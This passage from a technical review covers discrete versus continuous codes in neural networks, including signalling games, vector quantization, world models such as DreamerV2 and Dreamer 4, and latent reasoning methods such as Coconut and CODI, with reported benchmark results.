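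The objects in these games are also much simpler than thoughts. Their attributes are independent, and a message is complete when it has listed them. The meaning of a thought can also depend on how its parts are related. "Five is greater than three" and "three is greater than five" have the same parts, but only the first is true. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge that human languages do more than place symbols side by side, for instance when they apply a function to its arguments, but none of their measures tests for this. They used small recurrent networks and report that they couldn't get transformers to play the game successfully. In most of the games, the sender also sends only one message and never has to compute anything further from it, whereas much of a written token's benefit to a reasoning model is another pass through its layers.

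Like these agents, a reasoning model needs to use old messages for new purposes. Kaszyński froze a sender that had learned to support like-for-like comparisons, such as which ball is bouncier, and trained a new receiver to judge whether the first ball's elasticity was greater than the second ball's friction. It got 93.8% right on unseen combinations, compared with 92.2% for a sender and receiver trained on that question from the start and 87.5% for a pair with one large symbol. Blanking the symbol that carried a relevant property lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while blanking an irrelevant one lowered it by less than three. So the receiver could pick out the part it needed, which would also be useful when reading notes on an earlier reasoning step. With another compositional sender, Kaszyński asked for the elasticity of a single ball on a five-point scale, which looks easier. The receiver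 got 23% right, where guessing gives 20%, because the messages had kept what the original comparisons required but not the absolute value.

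## Discrete codes inside networks: module messages and world models

The agents in signalling games are separate networks, but a single network also has parts that send each other messages. In a transformer these parts are the positions in the text, which exchange vectors through attention. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, tested whether a network does better when its parts can exchange only entries from a shared codebook. They took the idea from human language, where two people can use the word "cat" to communicate even though their experiences of cats differ.

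### Messages between modules

When one part of the network produces a message of m numbers, the method cuts this vector into G segments, replaces each segment with the nearest of the codebook's L entries, and joins the results into a vector of the original size. This allows L^G different messages. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "John owns a car", which has 15 characters (counting spaces) from an alphabet of about 30. There are 30¹⁵ strings of this length, so one can carry up to 74 bits. Training updates the codebook along with the rest of the network, using the straight-through gradient and the two extra loss terms from van den Oord and colleagues.

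Only the messages get rounded. In the transformer version, each position in the last two layers computes

output = x + q(attention)

where x is the position's own vector and q is the rounding. Each position therefore keeps its full continuous state and adds a discrete message to it.

The paper also proves a bound on how well such a network generalizes. Let φ be any quantity that the network computes from a message, such as its error, and let α be the largest size φ can have. The theorem takes the messages that land on a given code and compares φ's average contribution over n training examples with its expected contribution on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

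α √[ (G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

For continuous messages, the corresponding limit is

α √[ (m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ] + ςR/√n

where R is the greatest length of a message vector and ς reflects how sharply φ responds to small changes in the message. The last term is the price of noise. It disappears with a codebook, because a slightly disturbed vector usually rounds to the same entry. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives about 0.05α for the 15-character message. The second gives 0.48α for a vector of 512 numbers, before the noise term.

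These are upper limits, so a looser limit doesn't show that continuous messages generalize worse. The gap between training and test results can also be small when both are poor, if the rounding discards something the task needs. And the theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, whereas most of the paper's experiments test examples from a different one.

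In one of these experiments, a graph neural network, whose nodes stand for objects, learned to predict how five objects on a grid move when pushed. When tested with only two or three objects, the version with rounded messages did significantly better. Rounding also raised the average score on all eight Atari games tested from a different starting frame, for example from 0.144 to 0.297 on Pong and from 0.199 to 0.288 on Alien. Liu and colleagues count six of these gains as statistically significant, but only five have a p-value below 0.05 in their table, and the p-value for Boxing is 0.69.

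The transformer answered questions about pictures of coloured shapes, with training and test data drawn from the same distribution. With eight segments per message, accuracy rose from 76% to 88% on questions about two objects and from 57.3% to 62.7% on questions about three. It hardly changed on questions about a single object (97.8% and 98.8%), where there is little to communicate. With one segment per message, the gains were smaller and varied a lot between runs.

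The results also depended on what was rounded. In a recurrent network that added up numbers, rounding the inputs or the updates to the network's own state helped much less than rounding the messages. In the graph network, rounding the signals before they were combined gave significantly worse and very erratic results. Liu and colleagues had also chosen tasks in which the information exchanged has a natural discrete description, such as whether something blocks an object's path. Their results are evidence for discrete messages between parts that keep their own continuous states, on tasks suited to such messages.

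### Why rounding can stop errors from growing

The vanishing noise term suggests a more general argument for discrete codes, which applies whenever a network repeatedly feeds its output back in as input. Suppose a network has to carry the number 3 through 100 steps, but it starts with 3.01 and each step increases the error by 5%. After 100 steps the error is 0.01 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3, so the network has about 4.3 instead of 3.

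Suppose the codes are the whole numbers and the network rounds to the nearest one after every step. The first step gives 3.0105, which rounds to 3, removing the error. Rounding only at the end would not recover the 3, because the error passes 0.5 at step 81 and the nearest whole number is then 4. If each step also added a new error of 0.01, the error without rounding would reach about 27, while the network that rounds after every step would still have exactly 3.

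Rounding works only while each step's error is smaller than half the gap between codes. If a disturbance of 0.6 turns 3 into 3.6, rounding gives 4. The error is now a full unit, and further rounding preserves it because 4 is also a valid code. The risk rises sharply as noise increases. With bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.1 at each step, the chance of rounding to a wrong code at least once in 100 steps is below one in 10,000, but at 0.2 it is about 71%.

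Rounding also helps only if the correct value is one of the codes. If the correct value is 3.3, rounding it to 3 creates an error thirty times the size of the one in the example. And if the network's computations shrink errors instead of enlarging them, rounding is unnecessary.

In a chain of thought, choosing a token rounds the hidden state. After "7 × 8 =", many slightly different hidden states lead to the same "56", so the next position starts from the same embedding each time. The key-value cache still holds unrounded vectors from lower layers, so rounding removes only some of the variation. If the model picks "54", the next position starts from the exact embedding of the wrong number.

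Image generators can fail in a similar way. Visual autoregressive (VAR) models draw an image in stages from coarse to fine, choosing discrete tokens at each stage. *Adversarial Error Correction for Visual Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted patches of noise at the fourth stage. The standard model treated the noise as part of the picture, and the distortion persisted and grew through stages five to nine. Having a finite vocabulary did not help the model recover from the corrupted context.

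### World models that predict in categories

A *world model* is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. An agent can practise on these predictions instead of in the real environment. The model uses each prediction as input for the next, so world models are a good place to look for the benefits of rounding.

The best-known discrete example is DreamerV2, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, trained on 55 Atari games. Its state has two parts. One is an ordinary continuous vector, h. The other, z, consists of 32 variables that each take one of 32 values, for a total of 160 bits. The model moves from one step to the next as follows, where a is the agent's action:

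h(t) = f( h(t−1), z(t−1), a(t−1) )

z(t) drawn from p( z | h(t) )

During training, a second network computes z using the actual image, and the predictor p learns to match z without the image. The agent then trains on imagined sequences of 15 steps. After 200 million frames, which took ten days on one graphics processor, its median score was 2.15 times that of a professional player. It was the first agent to reach human level on this benchmark by learning only inside a separately trained world model.

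DreamerV1 had used continuous latents, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. When Hafner and colleagues put these back into a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2, the categorical version did better on 42 games, worse on eight and about the same on five. The Gaussian latents lowered the median score from 1.64 to 1.08. They also lowered the score on the researchers' preferred measure, in which 1 means matching the human world record on every game, from 0.25 to 0.19. DreamerV2 had also changed how the predictor and the image network learn from each other, and undoing that change instead lowered this second score more, to 0.16.

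Hafner and colleagues say that they don't know why categories helped, and offer four guesses:

- A categorical distribution can represent several distinct futures. If an enemy may go left or right, it can give each a probability of one half, while a single Gaussian has to centre on something in between.
- The code is sparse. Written out as ones and zeros, z has 1,024 entries, of which only 32 are ones, and this may help the model generalize.
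- The straight-through gradient may make categorical variables easier to train.
- Categories may suit the abrupt events in Atari games, such as entering a new room.

Error correction isn't on the list, and it would be a poor explanation. An error that grows 5% per step only doubles over 15 steps. The vector h also passes between steps without rounding, so errors can still build up there.

### Which property of the code helps

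Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested the second guess. They trained world models on small grid worlds in which an agent has to get through a gap in a wall or fetch a key and open a door. They then compared the models' 30-step predictions with what happened. Models built on discrete codes were more accurate in the harder worlds, mainly because they predicted rare events such as picking up the key better. But once the networks were large enough, discrete and continuous versions did equally well.

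They then gave two world models the same discrete codes in different forms. One received each code as its codebook vector of 64 numbers, and the other as a *one-hot* vector, which has a one in the code's place and zeros everywhere else. Both forms are discrete and carry the same information, yet the one-hot model was far more accurate. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the code's sparse, binary form, and that discreteness as such may not matter. But the two models also made predictions differently. The one-hot model chose from a list of codes, while the other predicted a vector, which may not be a valid code unless the software rounds it again before the next step. Some of the accuracy gap could therefore still come from error correction.

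A sparse continuous code also helps test whether sparseness explains the benefit of discrete codes. Meyer and colleagues had agents learn in grid worlds whose layout changed every 40,000 or 100,000 steps. In the world with the wall, the average reward per layout was 382 with ordinary continuous codes, 574 with sparse continuous codes and 674 with discrete codes. In the world with the key, it was 866, 1,033 and 1,324, respectively. Sparseness seems to account for part of the benefit but not all of it. These agents started with codes that had already had some training. When everything began learning at once, the discrete codes were the slowest to become useful.

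One-hot codes worked poorly for simulated robots. In *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) placed their codes on a small grid so that similar states get similar codes. Each of 512 latent dimensions had 15 codes, in five rows of three. When they gave the next-state predictor one-hot codes instead, the agent couldn't solve the task at all. The best form for a code seems to depend on what it describes, since grid worlds are discrete to begin with, whereas a robot's joint angles have an order that one-hot codes discard.

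Agents needed less experience to learn with the grid codes than with continuous latents. The best version randomly sampled its next state from the predicted probabilities during training. A version trained by classification without this sampling did not show the same gain, so Scannell and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a different conclusion after tests in nine environments. Making the latents discrete brought no improvement, but training the model to classify the next state rather than minimize a distance did. Both papers attribute the benefit to how the model learns to predict, and neither explanation depends on rounding away errors.

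When it plans, Scannell and colleagues' agent averages all the codes, weighted by their probabilities, and passes the average to the next step without rounding it to a single code. The average usually isn't one of the codes. Their complete agent performed about as well as TD-MPC2, a leading agent with continuous latents, and adding the discrete latents to TD-MPC2 improved it.

The most carefully controlled comparison is *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, 2026), which trained small transformers of roughly the same size on the same data to predict the next frame of a simplified Pac-Man game. Some models chose each image patch from 2,401 tokens, which cover every valid patch, so the encoding lost no information. Others generated the patch's colours as continuous numbers. Because the game's rules are known, the researchers could check whether each predicted sequence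 was legal, even when the ghosts moved at random. The table gives the percentage of sequences still free of errors, averaged over 64 steps.

| Model | 1 random ghost | 3 random ghosts | 5 random ghosts | 1 fleeing ghost | 5 fleeing ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, always the most likely | 98.5 | 97.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 | 61.5 |
| Tokens, drawn at random | 92.2 | 73.9 | 52.6 | 98.7 | 47.9 |
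| Continuous, patch by patch | 69.6 | 47.4 | 27.5 | 94.6 | 45.0 |
| Continuous, whole frame at once | 60.2 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 99.2 | 34.2 |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, since both models produce random outcomes one patch at a time. Tokens do clearly better when ghosts move at random but only slightly better when they flee, which is more predictable. For walls, pellets and Pac-Man's own movements, all the models performed much more similarly.

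Rounding can't explain the difference, because the software also rounded the continuous models' output, changing each pixel to the nearest colour in the game's palette after every step before feeding the frame back in. The problem must therefore arise within a single prediction. Parisot and colleagues speculate that a continuous model with several plausible futures tends to produce an incoherent mixture of them, so a ghost that might go either way can disappear. This fits the first guess in the DreamerV2 paper, that categories are good at representing a choice between distinct futures.

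A model can choose legal moves without giving each move the right probability. A test with three random ghosts measured how closely models matched the correct probabilities, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The model that drew tokens patch by patch scored 0.30, and the continuous models scored 0.33 and 0.34. A token model that filled in the whole frame over several rounds scored 0.67, although its sequences were usually legal.

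### Unused codes and lost detail

Codebook collapse leaves most entries unused, which can give a codebook much less capacity than its size suggests. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) gives the usual intuition for the cause. Entries close to the encoder's outputs get chosen, and training moves them closer still. The others get little or no training signal, so they stay in place while the outputs drift away. If only 64 of 1,024 entries are in use, each code carries at most six bits instead of ten. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that the problem can be particularly severe in large codebooks, so adding entries is not a reliable way to increase the channel's capacity.

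Collapse has many remedies, so it is now more of an engineering problem than a reason to reject discrete codes. One of the oldest remedies replaces a dead entry with a randomly chosen vector. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) finds that standard methods avoid collapse only if the entries start out spread in much the same way as the encoder's outputs, and adds a training term that enforces this match. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) proposes two methods. One moves unchosen entries along with the encoder, and the other adjusts the whole codebook through a small transformer. Both used nearly all the entries on a set of photographs of faces. Scannell and colleagues avoided the problem by using a fixed grid, which has no entries to learn.

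Lost detail is harder to avoid, since rounding discards information. *Frequency Autoregressive Image Generation with Continuous Tokens* (2025) compared images rebuilt from discrete and continuous codes and found that the discrete codes preserved both fine detail and meaning less well. Image generators that work step by step also don't need a codebook. *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice from a list with a small diffusion model, which turns random noise into a continuous vector for each patch, and got strong results.

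But continuous vectors are harder to predict, because a wrong prediction can land anywhere. *Rethinking Discrete Tokens* (2025) predicts discrete tokens first, then uses them to guide the generation of continuous ones. This hybrid outperformed earlier step-by-step generators on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

World models can also suffer from lost detail. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) accept that discrete latents help keep errors from compounding, but point out that they may drop something small but important, such as a distant traffic light. Their agent, DIAMOND, learned Atari games inside a continuous model that generates the images themselves. After two hours of play per game, its mean score was 1.46 times the human score, a record at the time for agents trained entirely in a world model. Results varied widely by game. DIAMOND scored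 132.5 on Breakout, where DreamerV2's discrete successor, DreamerV3, scored 31, but only 19.7 on Bank Heist, where DreamerV3 scored 649.

Token models can lose some image detail without doing worse over many steps. Parisot and colleagues also tested a three-dimensional maze, using a codebook of 256 entries that blurred the image slightly. These models predicted the next frame less accurately, but over 64 steps they did about as well as token models with a lossless encoding. Continuous models were behind both at first but had nearly caught up by the end of training. The paper also cites an earlier comparison on driving videos in which a continuous model did better, although the two models differed in image quality too.

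### Continuous models that learn to correct errors

Besides rounding, a network can keep errors from growing by learning to correct them, if its training includes slightly wrong inputs. Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2024) did this for music in *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation*. Their model generates sound as a sequence of continuous vectors, and the output of such models normally gets worse as the piece goes on. Adding random noise to the inputs during training kept the quality steady over long sequences.

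Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, compared this remedy directly with tokens. Their transformers were given 50 positions of a planet in its orbit and predicted the next 50. One version divided space into bins and predicted a token for each coordinate, while the other predicted the coordinates as continuous numbers. When trained without added noise, the continuous version made small errors that grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. With large training sets, tokens did better than this version. But when the researchers added moderate noise to the training inputs, the continuous version beat the best token version at every training set size.

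Tokens had a particular disadvantage here because each bin starts with a random embedding, so the network has to learn from data which bins are next to each other. With thousands of bins, it learns this poorly. Using fewer bins makes these relationships easier to learn but the predictions coarser. A planet's position can be any number, so it is about the worst case for rounding, while whole-number arithmetic is about the best.

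The Dreamer series has gone the same way. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) traces its latents from continuous in the first version to discrete in the second and third, and back to continuous in the fourth. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built Dreamer 4 on a transformer that generates continuous latents. It receives slightly noisy versions of its own past outputs, which makes it robust to small mistakes in them. A person playing Minecraft inside the model's predictions completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best earlier model. An agent trained inside Dreamer 4 was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the real game. The task takes more than 20,000 actions, and the agent succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts.

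Dreamer 4 differs from DreamerV2 in architecture, training objective and scale, and its published tests of design choices don't include a discrete version. It therefore shows that a world model no longer needs categorical latents to work well, but not that continuous latents are better. The 2020 ablation is best read as a result about small recurrent networks with simple Gaussian latents, which could not represent several distinct futures at once. Diffusion and related methods can do this, at least in principle, and most of the large world models that followed use them.

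It is less clear that training with noise would work as well for latent reasoning. Music, orbits and videos come with a recorded next step, so a network can learn to predict the correct step from a noisy input. Hidden reasoning states have no such record, so a latent reasoner trained only on its final answers has to learn indirectly which disturbances to remove and which differences to keep.

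## Coconut: reasoning with hidden states instead of words

A model learning to reason in vectors has no example vectors to imitate, but its training can start from written solutions. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) taught a model to reason in writing, then replaced the written steps with hidden states, one step at a time. They called the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought", and it has become the usual reference point for work on latent reasoning.

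### Replacing the written steps

Coconut changes one connection in the model. After the question, the software inserts a marker that switches the model into latent mode. From then on the model samples no tokens. It feeds the last hidden state at each position straight in as the input at the next one, until another marker switches it back to writing. If latent mode begins at position i, the inputs up to a later position t are

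[e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …, hₜ₋₁]

where e(x) is a token's embedding and h is the top layer's output after normalization. Hao and colleagues call each h in this sequence a *continuous thought*. They tried training the model to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

One of their example problems shows how the training works. A man lets his grass grow from 2 inches to 4 at half an inch a month, then pays $100 to have it cut. How much does he pay per year? The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Training goes through these stages:

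1. The model learns to write all four steps and the answer.
2. Two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model learns to write the other three.
3. Four thoughts replace the first two steps, and later six replace the first three.
4. The remaining written step goes too, so the model produces six thoughts and then the answer.

The training error counts only the text after the thoughts, so training pushes the thoughts to make that text easier to predict, not to encode the steps they replaced. Gradients pass through the thoughts without the workarounds that discrete tokens need. But each thought depends on the one before, so training with n thoughts takes n + 1 passes in sequence, and the method loses much of the speed of parallel teacher forcing.

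### Which method led on each benchmark

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on three sets of problems. GSM8k contains grade-school maths problems. In ProntoQA, the model has to judge whether a statement follows from made-up facts such as "every lorpus is floral". Hao and colleagues created ProsQA to require more planning. Its facts form a graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links, and the model has to choose which of two concepts applies to an individual such as Tom. The shortest path to the right answer averages 3.8 links, and many other links don't lead to it.

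The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Pause tokens" work like the filler dots described earlier.

| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| iCoT: written steps removed token by token, nothing put in their place | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
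| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Coconut's curriculum, no thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's curriculum, pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

Coconut didn't come first on any of the three benchmarks. Written reasoning beat it by almost nine points on GSM8k. On ProntoQA, the version with pause tokens answered every question correctly, though most methods came close. On ProsQA, Coconut scored 97.0% against 77.5% for written reasoning, but iCoT did slightly better without feeding any vectors back into the model, and Coconut's own curriculum with the thoughts left out reached 95.5%. Nearly all of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA therefore comes from the curriculum, and at most a point or two from the continuous thoughts.

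The 77.5% is also a weak baseline. Written reasoning barely improved on answering directly, probably because the training solutions contain only the correct path, so the model has to name the right first link before it has written any search. Hao and colleagues found that the model often went down a wrong branch and then either invented a link or ended at the wrong concept. They didn't include a model trained to write out a search, including dead ends, which would be the natural comparison for a method that is supposed to search.

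GSM8k gives better evidence that the continuous thoughts themselves help. With the same curriculum, the model scored ten points higher with them than with pause tokens, so it gained from passing results back to its lower layers and not just from having more positions. Written reasoning still scored higher, but its roughly 25 tokens allow some 300 sequential layer computations in the 12-layer GPT-2, while six thoughts allow 72. Coconut was faster, taking 0.09 seconds per problem compared with 0.26 for written reasoning.

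### CODI: learning from one position

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that the curriculum was holding Coconut back on arithmetic, because anything the model fails to learn at one stage carries over to the next. Their method has no stages. One model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it learns to write the solution and the answer. As the student, it sees only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. In both tasks the words "The answer is:" come before the answer, and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's:

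L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·(1/M) Σₗ |sg[hₗ(teacher)] − hₗ(student)|

The sum runs over the model's M layers, L_teacher and L_student are the ordinary errors in predicting text, and "sg" again means the software treats the bracketed term as a constant. The written solution thus influences the thoughts through a single position. Without the alignment term, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also cut the last step from the teacher's solution, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step, and its hidden state would then contain little reasoning for the student to learn from. With the step left in, accuracy was 31.7%.

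CODI scored 43.7%, almost matching the 44.1% that written reasoning got in the same set-up. It scored almost ten points more than Coconut with the same base model and the same number of thoughts, so much of Coconut's deficit on arithmetic came from its training and not from a limit on what six vectors can hold. Shen and colleagues could often decode intermediate results from CODI's thoughts. They also trained GPT-2 to write only those results, and it scored 34.0%, which suggests that CODI's vectors held other information too.

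### A vector that holds several branches

Hao and colleagues also explained the ProsQA result by suggesting that a continuous thought might keep several possible next steps open at once. In one problem, they made the model switch back to writing after one thought, and it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. The model could not easily have switched branches if the first thought had committed it to "lempus". They compared the process to breadth-first search, which explores all branches one level at a time. Researchers call a state that keeps several options open a *superposition*.

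Suppose a model is asked which of F and G can be reached from A in a small graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G. If the model writes out a path, it must begin with B or C. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D. It could list both B and C and follow each in turn, but this uses extra tokens, and the number of branches can grow quickly in a larger graph.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed how a transformer could follow all the branches together. In their construction, the thought after c steps is the sum of the embeddings u of every node in V_c, the set of nodes within c links of the start, scaled to length one:

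thought(c) = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, over all v in V_c

In the example, the first thought is (A + B + C)/√3. The second adds D and E, and the third adds F. The model then compares the third thought with the two candidates, F and G. If all embeddings are at right angles, F scores 1/√6, or about 0.41, and G scores zero.

Two layers are enough for this. The first layer copies the start and end of each link onto the marker that follows the link in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start it already contains and adds the ends of those links to itself. A feed-forward step then removes weak, accidental components and gives the rest equal weight.

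Zhu and colleagues prove that some two-layer transformer with fixed parameters picks the reachable candidate in every directed graph up to a given size, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter D, the length of the longest shortest path between its nodes. The theorem assumes that exactly one candidate is reachable, that the input stays below a maximum length, that each node has its own token, and that the embeddings are exactly perpendicular. Perpendicular embeddings need at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, although Zhu and colleagues point out that nearly perpendicular ones could fit in fewer. The theorem shows that a transformer can represent this solution but doesn't establish whether training would find it.

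For comparison, the best known construction with written tokens and a fixed number of layers needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. This is an upper bound, so a faster written method may exist. Zhu and colleagues leave proving otherwise to future work, so the theorem doesn't establish that text is worse.

They also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems of three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it solved nearly all of them, while written reasoning solved about 75%, or 83% with 12 layers. At the first step, the thoughts gave links from reachable nodes an average attention score of 2.12 and other links 0.04, much as in the construction. During training, the model had seen only the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, studies how training produces this behaviour. It uses only the same kind of graph problem, so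 it doesn't show that the behaviour appears elsewhere.

### What sampled text can do that latent thought cannot

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, asked more generally which problems each kind of reasoning can solve in a given number of steps. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, because four of the additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In their analysis, written reasoning does one operation per token, so the steps it needs are proportional to the total number of operations (the computation's size). Latent reasoning can do a whole round per step, so it needs steps in proportion to the number of rounds (the depth).

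With about (log n)ᵏ steps on inputs of length n, latent reasoning solves exactly the problems in the complexity class TCᵏ, which circuits of that depth can solve. Written reasoning with the same number of steps stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. If these classes differ, as researchers usually assume, latent reasoning can solve more problems in the same number of steps. But the latent model in this comparison may grow with the size of the computation, so its parallelism requires more width. Xu and Sato ran their experiments on looped transformers because they found Coconut harder to train. On graph problems of size 32, the looped transformers scored 99.0% with six loops, while written reasoning scored 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64.

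Text has an advantage when randomness is useful. Suppose a model has to estimate how many settings of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfy a formula such as "(a and b) or (c and not d)". A long list has far too many settings to check, but good methods can estimate the number from random samples. A model that samples its tokens can use them as random draws. Coconut's thoughts involve no randomness, so the same question always leads to the same thoughts. Xu and Sato prove that, for some estimation problems, written reasoning can reach any chosen accuracy in a reasonable number of steps, while deterministic latent reasoning cannot. The same holds for drawing evenly from a set of solutions. In their experiments on graph colouring, written reasoning covered the valid colourings more evenly than the looped model, which favoured a small subset.

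This proof assumes that some problems of this kind have an efficient randomised method but no efficient deterministic one. That is a weakness, because many complexity theorists conjecture that efficient randomised algorithms have efficient deterministic counterparts. The result also depends on randomness rather than words, so it would not apply to a latent model with added noise. Shen and colleagues list the lack of randomness among CODI's limitations because written reasoning lets one sample several chains and take the most common answer.

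Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, argue that text has another advantage, the error correction by rounding described in the previous section. Latent reasoning has no such step, so small errors carry over. They give the expected squared error after M steps as

d·σ²·(1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²)

where d is the number of coordinates, σ² is the variance of the noise added to each coordinate at each step, and L is the most that one step can stretch a difference between two states. This is really a worst case, since a step may stretch most errors by less than L. When Zou and colleagues added noise to GPT-2's hidden states on GSM8k, written reasoning was unaffected up to a threshold and then failed sharply, while Coconut got worse from the start. On ProsQA, Coconut held up much better.

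Zou and colleagues conclude that accumulated error explains Coconut's 34.1% on GSM8k. CODI is strong evidence against this, because it also passes six unrounded vectors in a row and nearly matches written reasoning. Six steps also leave little room for errors to build up. If each step stretches the errors by 5%, the formula gives only about 7.8 times the variance of a single step. Accumulated error may matter more in chains of hundreds of thoughts, but neither Coconut nor CODI has been tested on chains that long.

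### Removing, swapping and erasing the thoughts

If a model reasons in its continuous thoughts, altering them should change its answers. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Superposition?* using the original set-up, a pretrained GPT-2 with Coconut training on ProsQA. The model scored 99.0% with its six thoughts and still scored 96.6% when they were removed and it answered straight from the question. The researchers also tracked which concepts dominated the hidden states. In a model that reasons in writing, the next correct link dominated at first and the final answer took over at the end. In Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start, so the model had apparently found it in a single pass and kept it through the later thoughts.

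Small models that they trained from random parameters, on a simplified version of ProsQA, behaved differently:

| Correct answers | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The two-layer model relied on its thoughts, which gave substantial weight to both the correct next node and its wrong neighbours, as the superposition argument predicts. The thoughts made no difference in the 12-layer model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that models with enough capacity tend to learn shortcuts. They also blame pretraining, which teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers, where Coconut takes its vector. Pretraining can't fully explain the two-layer case, because a model that first learned to reason in writing still developed superposition.

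So Zhu and colleagues' explanation holds for the two-layer model they studied, but not for the pretrained GPT-2 whose 97% score it was meant to explain. GPT-2 has enough layers to solve most of the problems without searching step by step.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, first reproduced the GPT-2 results almost exactly. They then gave four larger models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and replaced each model's reasoning on one question with its reasoning on another. With written reasoning, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points, and more than half of the answers changed. With Coconut's thoughts, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points, and 8% to 23% of answers changed.

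Zhang and colleagues also pushed hidden states in a direction associated with a happier tone. In Llama 3 8B, doing this during written reasoning raised the share of answers with the intended tone from 26% to 100%. Doing it to the continuous thoughts raised the share only from 3% to 3.75%. The researchers describe the continuous thoughts as placeholders.

Both tests are somewhat unfair to Coconut. The models learned their continuous thoughts from ProntoQA's problems about fictional creatures, so there is little reason to expect useful thoughts about law or chemistry. A written chain also has many more positions to push than five thoughts do. Still, the results show that a Coconut model can score well on a benchmark while its thoughts contribute almost nothing. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% on MMLU with its own thoughts and 61.0% with substituted ones.

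In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on multi-step questions accompanied by a passage that hinted at the answer. The model scored near 100% with helpful hints, 13% without hints and almost zero when the hints pointed to a wrong answer. But any model might learn to rely on such hints. The only comparison with written reasoning comes from the first round of training, before continuous thoughts were introduced. A fair test would have trained a written-reasoning model for as long as the Coconut model.

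*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results for the thoughts. It tests Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. The researchers replaced one of the six thoughts with zeros and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8k, the answer changed in 10% to 20% of cases or more for several of the models. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it changed in mostly below 10% of cases. Some steps mattered much more than others. Stronger models changed their answers less often than weaker ones, and CODI did so less often than Coconut.

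A vector of zeros is unlike anything these models normally receive, so some of the changes may come from the unfamiliar input rather than lost reasoning. Still, the difference between the two datasets suggests that the models use the thoughts for arithmetic but not for questions they can answer in one pass, which agrees with Hao's comparison with pause tokens.

Li and colleagues also traced how a change at one step affects later ones. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next, but in latent reasoning the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought directly to the last. To look for superposition, they used yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs of the same model gave both answers. The model's output probabilities strongly favored one answer from early on, but a separate reading of the hidden states found support for both until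 the final step. This is a weak form of superposition, because keeping two answers open is much less than following several lines of reasoning in parallel. The researchers had also picked questions on which the model was already undecided.

### How far the result carries

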